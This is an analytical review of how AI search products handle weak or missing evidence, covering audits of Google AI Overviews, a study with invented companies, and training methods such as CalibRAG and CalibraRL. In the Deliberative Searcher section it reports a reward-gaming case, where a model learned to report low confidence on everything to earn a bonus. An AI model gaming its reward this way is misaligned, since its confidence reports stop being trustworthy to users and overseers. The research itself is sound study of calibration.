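A larger audit covered the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The AI start-up Oumi conducted it for the *New York Times*, using 4,326 searches. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* dates the two results to October and February.

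The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% in the first round to 56% in the second. Together with the accuracy figures, this means the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%. So a product can become more accurate while its answers become harder for users to check. Support may have dropped because the newer model may answer more questions from its training, or Google may have changed how it selects links.

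Google objected that the study had "serious holes". Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether answers were correct and its own model to judge whether the links supported them. It says it checked the judges' error rates by hand and adjusted for them. The audit also provides little evidence about abstention. Withholding an overview is the closest this product comes to declining to answer, but when Google showed no overview, Oumi repeated the search several times. The 91% therefore describes accuracy only when an overview appears.

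Assistants still failed on breaking news in early 2026. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a test by *Wired* with questions about the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Some assistants gave wildly inaccurate answers, including "That didn't happen". An assistant could give that answer because it never searched or because its search returned only older pages. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a study by Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, but this rate alone doesn't show how many errors followed a poor search.

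### Companies that don't exist

*Attribute or Abstain* (Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed, 2026), a small study of business information, is the best recent test of whether a search system declines to answer when it should. It uses 150 queries about companies in six African countries, where many firms have little public information online. Of the queries, 84 were requests for companies of a certain kind, 42 were about a named real company, and 24 were about companies the researchers had invented. The only correct response to a query about an invented company is to leave every field blank.

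In November 2026, the researchers ran three systems that all used the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The first, a keyword retriever, searched a fixed collection of pages. The second, a simple web system, read the top five Google results. The third, Konexium V1, is an agent that plans its own searches, visits company websites and is meant to check each company before reporting it.

On average, the cited pages supported 98% of the two simple systems' claims, and both systems left every field blank for all 24 invented companies. They still answered many questions about real companies. Where a public source existed, the web system correctly filled in 78% of the fields and the keyword system 63%. Their instructions required a source for each value and a blank if no source stated it, which partly explains the 98%. But the web system's results show that a current model can consistently decline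 to answer when its search returns nothing suitable and its instructions allow a blank.

Konexium averaged 68%, and its failures were mostly on questions about a named company. It answered none of these 66 questions correctly. It did no research for 45 of them and ran a generic search for the other 21, and in 20 of those 21 it reported companies other than the one named. When asked about the invented Benue Crestline Agro Industries Ltd, it returned 17 real firms, almost all consultancies or similar businesses. It did much better on requests for companies of a certain kind, where 84% of its claims were supported.

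Gibba and colleagues found that when Konexium left a field blank, the information was unavailable 52% of the time, compared with 85% for the web system. About 47% of the fields that the researchers could classify were unavailable, so a system that left every field blank would have been right about 47% of the time. Users could therefore learn almost nothing from Konexium's blanks about whether the information existed, and the blanks were not a sign of caution. In the five cases where Konexium searched for an invented company, it reported other companies each time instead of declining.

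The concentration of failures depends on how the researchers scored answers about the wrong company. The two human annotators marked a claim about a different, real consultancy as supported when a page about that consultancy backed it. By their labels, 97% of the Konexium claims in the sample they checked were supported, compared with 50% under the study's written rule, which counts a different company as an error. The rule is sensible, because well-sourced facts about one company don't help someone who asked about another. Gibba and colleagues say the human check failed, so their support figures rest on one AI judge and its agreement with a second.

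Gibba founded Konexium, so he had no obvious reason to make it look bad. But the study covers only one agent, before its public launch, and that agent's main fault was losing track of the question. The study therefore gives little reason to think that agents in general handle weak evidence worse than simple systems do.

### Why the cause stays hidden

Suppose ChatGPT names the wrong article for an excerpt and gives no sign of doubt. Any of the following could have happened:

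- The product never ran a search.
- The search returned nothing, and the model guessed.
- The search returned a short preview of a similar article, with nothing to show that it was a poor match.
- The model read the full text of a similar article, which didn't contain the excerpt, and named it anyway.
- The model noted its doubts while working but left them out of the answer.

An audit can reliably count wrong answers given without a hedge, and each one is a real failure of the product. But the user sees the same wrong answer whatever the cause, and only some of these failures come from a model that ignored weak evidence. If the model had only a preview of a similar article, it may have had no sign that anything was wrong, and the company would need to improve the search or pass on more of the page. If the model read the full text and still named that article, better search information might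 not help. An audit usually can't distinguish these cases, but an experiment can do so by fixing the evidence the model receives.

Occasionally an answer includes evidence that contradicts it. On May 30, 2025, Copilot wrote that Francis was the current pope and also that he had died on April 21, citing the same Wikipedia page for both claims. Because he had died only weeks earlier, the date almost certainly came from the search.

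The Tow Center researchers acknowledge that running each query only once adds further uncertainty. A product that answered wrongly without a hedge might decline if asked again. Gibba and colleagues ran their queries twice, and the simple systems made the same decision to answer or leave a blank for 97% to 99% of the fields about named companies. Konexium did so for only 68%, so a single run of a system that unstable is weak evidence of how it would treat any particular question.

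To find the cause of an unmarked error, an auditor would need the product's records of the queries it sent, the results that came back, the text that reached the model and any scores that came with that text.

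## Training and system designs that pass retrieval uncertainty to the answer

A company that runs a search product has records that outside auditors lack, and it can use them to change what the user sees. It can choose better passages before the model writes, score the answer afterwards, or train the model to report doubt and abstain. Researchers have tried all three approaches, mostly on small open models.

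### Choosing passages by whether they lead to correct answers

Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, rank passages by how likely each one is to lead a user to a correct decision, instead of by how well it matches the query. Their system, CalibRAG, adds a predictor that reads the query and one passage and estimates this probability before the model writes anything. They created its training data in four steps:

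1. A retriever finds 20 passages for each training question.
2. A language model writes guidance for the user from each passage.
3. Another model plays the user, reads the guidance and answers the question ten times.
4. GPT-4o-mini marks the ten answers, and the share that are correct becomes the target for that query and passage.

If seven of the ten answers are right, the target is 0.7. Training then minimises

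loss = −[b × log(f) + (1 − b) × log(1 − f)]

where b is the target and f is the forecast. The loss is lowest when f equals b, so exaggerating in either direction raises it. Unlike a retrieval score, the forecast also reflects how well the model reads the text and what it remembers, because the targets come from finished answers.

In use, CalibRAG scores 20 passages and keeps the best one. If its forecast is below 0.5, the system can rewrite the query and search once more. The user then receives the guidance and the forecast.

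On HotpotQA, CalibRAG led to correct answers on 42.4% of questions, compared with 38.5% when a language model reranked the passages and 35.0% with a standard reranker. Its calibration error was 0.106, compared with 0.248 and 0.477 for the rerankers. These calibration figures overstate CalibRAG's advantage because the researchers treated the rerankers' relevance scores as probabilities of being right. CalibRAG also scored higher on AUROC, which avoids this problem, by 0.72 to 0.61. The advantage held on three sets of medical questions with a medical retriever that was new to the predictor. Compared with Self-RAG, which trains a model to judge its own passages, CalibRAG was only about one percentage point more accurate on each of two benchmarks, but its calibration error was roughly half as large.

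The forecast appears next to the guidance but doesn't affect its wording, so guidance with a forecast of 0.3 can sound as firm as guidance with a forecast of 0.9. CalibRAG also has no rule for declining if the second search fails. Since language models played all the users, the experiments don't show whether people would take the forecast into account.

### Filtering passages with a statistical guarantee

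A developer can also remove weak passages before giving the rest to the model. Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, set the cutoff with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to limit how often a rule makes a certain kind of error. Their system splits documents into snippets of about 500 characters and scores each as 1 minus either its embedding similarity or a relevance rating from GPT-4o, so more relevant snippets get lower scores.

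The developer chooses α, the share of relevant snippets they are willing to lose, and collects n snippets already labelled as relevant. The cutoff is the k-th lowest score among them, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 labelled snippets and an α of 0.10, k is 90. If the 90th lowest score is 0.42, the system keeps every new snippet that scores 0.42 or less. A new relevant snippet is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being kept.

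This argument works only if new snippets resemble the labelled ones. A snippet counts as "relevant" if Llama 3.3 labelled it that way, and the researchers checked only 10% of the labels by hand. The 90% is an average over all relevant snippets, so the filter could still lose most of the relevant snippets for a hard topic.

For retrieval uncertainty, the main limitation is that the guarantee covers only the loss of good snippets, not how many bad ones remain or whether the answer is right. If the search found nothing relevant, the guarantee holds trivially because there are no good snippets to lose. The article about Claude Shannon's childhood in Gaylord would probably pass the filter, because it closely matches a question about where he was born.

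On one test collection, with an α of 0.05, the embedding filter removed 22% of the retrieved text and a measure of answer quality rose from 0.69 to 0.72. With an α of 0.20, it removed 53% and quality was 0.68, which the researchers could not distinguish from the unfiltered result. They also report that an ordinary similarity cutoff removed 35% of the text and kept 76% of relevant snippets, while the conformal filter removed the same amount with a 90% target. This is puzzling because the conformal filter also applies a single similarity cutoff, and two such cutoffs that remove the same amount should keep the same snippets. Part of the gap may come from averaging, since the 76% is a mean over queries.

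The model receives no information about how much the filter removed. A developer could provide that information, or treat an empty result as a reason to abstain, but Chakraborty and colleagues tested neither.

### Scoring the answer afterwards

Kamthan (2026), in *AB-RAG*, lets the model answer first and then calculates a confidence from three signals:

confidence = 0.7 × certainty + 0.05 × agreement + 0.25 × separation

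- **Certainty** is the average token probability of the answer. For models that don't reveal token probabilities, it is the share of three sampled answers that match the most common one.
- **Agreement** is the embedding similarity between the answer and the retrieved text, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- **Separation** is the variance of the passages' relevance scores. A high variance is supposed to mean that the system clearly told relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

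If the confidence is below 0.6, the system adds five more passages and the model answers again, for up to three rounds.

Suppose a search for Shannon's birthplace returns the childhood article and four unrelated pages. The model answers "Gaylord" in all three samples, so certainty is 1. Let agreement be 0.8. The article scores far above the other four pages, which gives a separation of about 0.16. The confidence is then

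0.7 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.78

This confidence is above 0.6, so the system returns the wrong answer. With invented weights of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65, the confidence would be 0.44 and the system would retrieve more. But a reliable biography would stand out from four unrelated pages just as clearly, so the right answer would also get 0.44.

The separation signal also doesn't reflect how large the differences between scores were, because Kamthan's code first stretches the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Five nearly identical scores of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.09 give a separation of 0.24, which is higher than the separation for a single clear match. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25, so this signal adds at most about 0.06 to the confidence. With three sampled answers, the 0.6 threshold therefore only tests whether all three agree,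 since three matching answers give a confidence of at least 0.70 and two give at most 0.58.

The published formula has a maximum value of about 0.81, yet the published results include runs that stopped early with a threshold of 0.90, so the results may come from an earlier set of weights.

Even so, answers with higher confidence were more often correct. When Claude Haiku answered 200 questions from the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, 57.6% of the 139 answers at or above the confidence threshold exactly matched the expected answer, and none of the 61 below it did. For the small model Llama 3.2 3B on HotpotQA, 51.6% of the 155 answers at or above the threshold matched, compared with 22.2% of the 45 below it. Wording may partly explain why none of Claude Haiku's low-confidence answers matched, because wordy answers often fail exact matching and are also more likely to differ from one sample to the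 next.

Certainty alone did better than the full confidence formula. For Claude Haiku, its AUROC was 0.776 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.733 for the formula, and 0.769 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.682. Agreement with the text did worse than chance, which Kamthan attributes to comparing answers of a few words with long passages. AB-RAG's useful signal therefore comes mostly from agreement among samples, which is vulnerable to retrieval-state lock-in.

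### Rewards for well-placed confidence

Instead of adding a component, researchers can train the model itself. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deliberative Searcher*, trained search agents to report a confidence from 0 to 10 after each search or page they read, and again with the final answer. Yin and colleagues presented the work in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on language technology. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. An attempt in the wrong format earns nothing. Any other attempt earns

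reward = 0.1 + 0.9 × correct + λ × reliable

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. "Reliable" is 1 if a right answer has a confidence of at least 5 or a wrong answer has a confidence below 5, and 0 otherwise. If λ were 0.5, a confident right answer would earn 1.5, an unsure right answer 1.0, an unsure wrong answer 0.6 and a confident wrong answer 0.1.

The training program raises λ when fewer than 90% of answers are reliable and lowers it when more are. When the researchers instead fixed λ at 0.1, the model began to report low confidence on everything after about 100 training steps. Reporting low confidence earns the reliability bonus on every wrong answer, so a model that is often wrong can easily increase its reward this way.

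Averaged over five benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model gave confident wrong answers 2% of the time, compared with 54% for R1-Searcher, one of four baselines of that size. The four baselines ranged from 48% to 70%. The model's accuracy was 35%, compared with 34% for R1-Searcher. The 72-billion-parameter version gave confident wrong answers on 9% of questions, down from 41% before training, and its accuracy rose from 31% to 48%.

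Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to answer from five retrieved Wikipedia passages or write "I don't know". Their reward for an answer depends on its average token probability, which they use as its confidence:

reward for answering = 2 × correct − 1 − 0.5 × (confidence − correct)²

A wrong answer earns about −1.41 with a confidence of 0.9 and −1.05 with a confidence of 0.3. The reward for abstaining depends on how the model's other attempts at the same question turned out, with 32 attempts per question in all. From the attempts that gave an answer, the program estimates q, the probability that the model's accuracy on this question is below 50%:

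reward for abstaining = 0.5 × (2q − 1)

If one such attempt was right and three were wrong, q is about 0.81 and the reward for abstaining is 0.31. If three were right and one was wrong, q is 0.19 and the reward is −0.31. The reward for abstaining is never higher than for a right answer and always higher than for a wrong one.

The closest baseline, TruthRL, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With Llama, 68.7% of CalibraRL's answers were right on average over three benchmarks, compared with 64.6% for TruthRL. With Qwen, the figures were 65.2% and 60.3%. Removing either the confidence penalty or the variable reward for abstaining lowered CalibraRL's averages by only one or two points. The researchers fixed the random seed for all runs, so it is unclear how much such small differences would vary with other seeds.

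CalibraRL also reduced calibration error on the answered questions by 31% on average, apparently without making the models less confident. On Natural Questions, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.318 to 0.193, while its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 43% to 69%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence rose from about 75% to 88%. Training therefore seems to have taught it to withhold answers that were likely to be wrong and made it more confident in the rest.

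### Whether these systems just answer less

A model can avoid confident errors by rarely committing to an answer. This concern doesn't apply to CalibRAG or the conformal filter, which change the passages and don't make the system abstain. Coverage, the share of questions a system answers, can show whether the two trained systems avoid errors this way.

Neither paper lists coverage directly, but it can be calculated from the published figures. For Deliberative Searcher, an answer can count as given if its confidence is at least 5. The 7B model's answers were reliable 75% of the time and confidently wrong 2% of the time, so the other 23% were right answers with low confidence. Its accuracy was 35%, so 12% of its answers were both right and confident. The table shows approximate averages per 100 questions. TruthRL and CalibraRL appear once for each of the two models.

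| System | Answers given | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher 7B | 88 | 34 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, untrained | 69 | 21 | 48 |
| Deliberative Searcher 7B | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, untrained | 71 | 30 | 41 |
| Deliberative Searcher 72B | 41 | 32 | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted to abstain if unsure | 64 | 33 | 31 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthRL | 63 | 42 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B, CalibraRL | 50 | 36 | 14 |
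| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted to abstain if unsure | 75 | 39 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthRL | 61 | 38 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CalibraRL | 59 | 40 | 19 |

The objection is largely right about the smaller Deliberative Searcher. The model is confident in about one answer in seven, and it reports low confidence in roughly two thirds of its correct answers. This is nearly as restrictive as Julka's three-check rule. With live web search, it was confident on about 3% to 6% of questions. A model with the same accuracy that always reported low confidence would make no confident errors there and would score 85% for reliability. The trained model scored 89% and 86% on the two live-search benchmarks.

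The 72B version does better, giving slightly more confident right answers than the untrained model and far fewer confident wrong ones. Part of this improvement comes from better searching, as Yin and colleagues showed by giving the untrained 72B model the documents that the trained one had found. On the three Wikipedia benchmarks, the untrained model then gave about 44 confident right answers and 23 confident wrong ones per 100 questions, while the trained model gave 38 and 9. With the same documents, training therefore reduced confident right answers by about six per 100 questions and confident wrong ones by 14.

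With Llama, CalibraRL gave about six fewer wrong answers than TruthRL and six fewer right ones, so its higher accuracy came entirely from answering less. With Qwen, it gave about four fewer wrong answers than TruthRL and two more right ones. Both models gave fewer wrong answers after CalibraRL training than before it, and no fewer right ones.

CalibraRL loses more right answers when compared with a model that almost never abstains. Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and that model gave about 54 right answers and 46 wrong ones. CalibraRL gave 18 fewer right answers and 32 fewer wrong ones. This trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

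### What the tests covered

| System | What responds to weak evidence | Live web search | Unfamiliar retriever | Contradictory sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalibRAG | A separate predictor | No | Yes, a medical one | No |
| Conformal filter | A separate filter | No | No | No |
| AB-RAG | A separate formula | No | No | No |
| Deliberative Searcher | The model | Yes | Yes, Google | No separate test |
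| CalibraRL | The model | No | No | No |

Deliberative Searcher ran the most demanding test, training its model on a stored copy of Wikipedia and then testing it with Google. CalibraRL kept the same retriever but tested Llama on new question sets. After training on TriviaQA, Llama gave more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA, so a habit of abstaining that suits one kind of question may not suit another.

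The lack of tests with contradictory sources is a serious gap, since *NOVA* found the largest calibration errors when passages disagreed and included such passages in its fine-tuning. CalibRAG passes on only one passage, so if the others gave a different answer, neither the model nor the user would learn of it. The conformal filter should keep both sides of a disagreement if both are relevant, but the model still has to report the disagreement.

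Yin and colleagues give one example of confidence following the evidence. Their agent had to work out how many more layers one language model has than another. Its confidence was 4 after the first search, fell to 2 when the next results were ambiguous, and rose to 8 and then 9 as it read the sources. Confidence should change this way, but this is one selected case, and training rewarded only the final confidence.

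### What a successful repair shows about untreated models

CalibRAG's predictor works with only the query, one passage and a setting for how much the simulated user's answers vary as input, so the query and passage must contain clues about whether an answer based on the passage will be right. Jang and colleagues built the predictor by adding a small trained component to the answering model, so a model of that kind can evidently detect those clues after training.

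In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the 7B model was confidently wrong on 41% of the Wikipedia questions before training and 5% after. The documents were identical, so they can't explain the difference. The model may have already detected that the evidence was weak without reporting it, or training may have taught it to look for signs it had previously missed. The results fit both explanations, so they don't show whether the model was using those signs before training. Finding out would require looking inside the model before it was trained.

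A large improvement from training doesn't prove that the untrained model was ignoring the clues. When the untrained 72B model was given the trained 72B model's documents, about two thirds of its confident answers were right, compared with about one in ten of its unsure ones. Its confidence was therefore already quite informative about whether an answer was right, and training mainly raised the model's threshold for being confident.

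The clues may also have little to do with retrieval. Both training methods reward a model for identifying when it is likely to be wrong, and a model can learn to do this from the question alone. Suppose a trained model reads the article about Shannon's childhood and declines to say where he was born. It may have declined because the article gives no birthplace, or because it learned in training that answers to birthplace questions are often wrong. If it still declined after a researcher replaced the article with a reliable biography, it would be responding only to the question.
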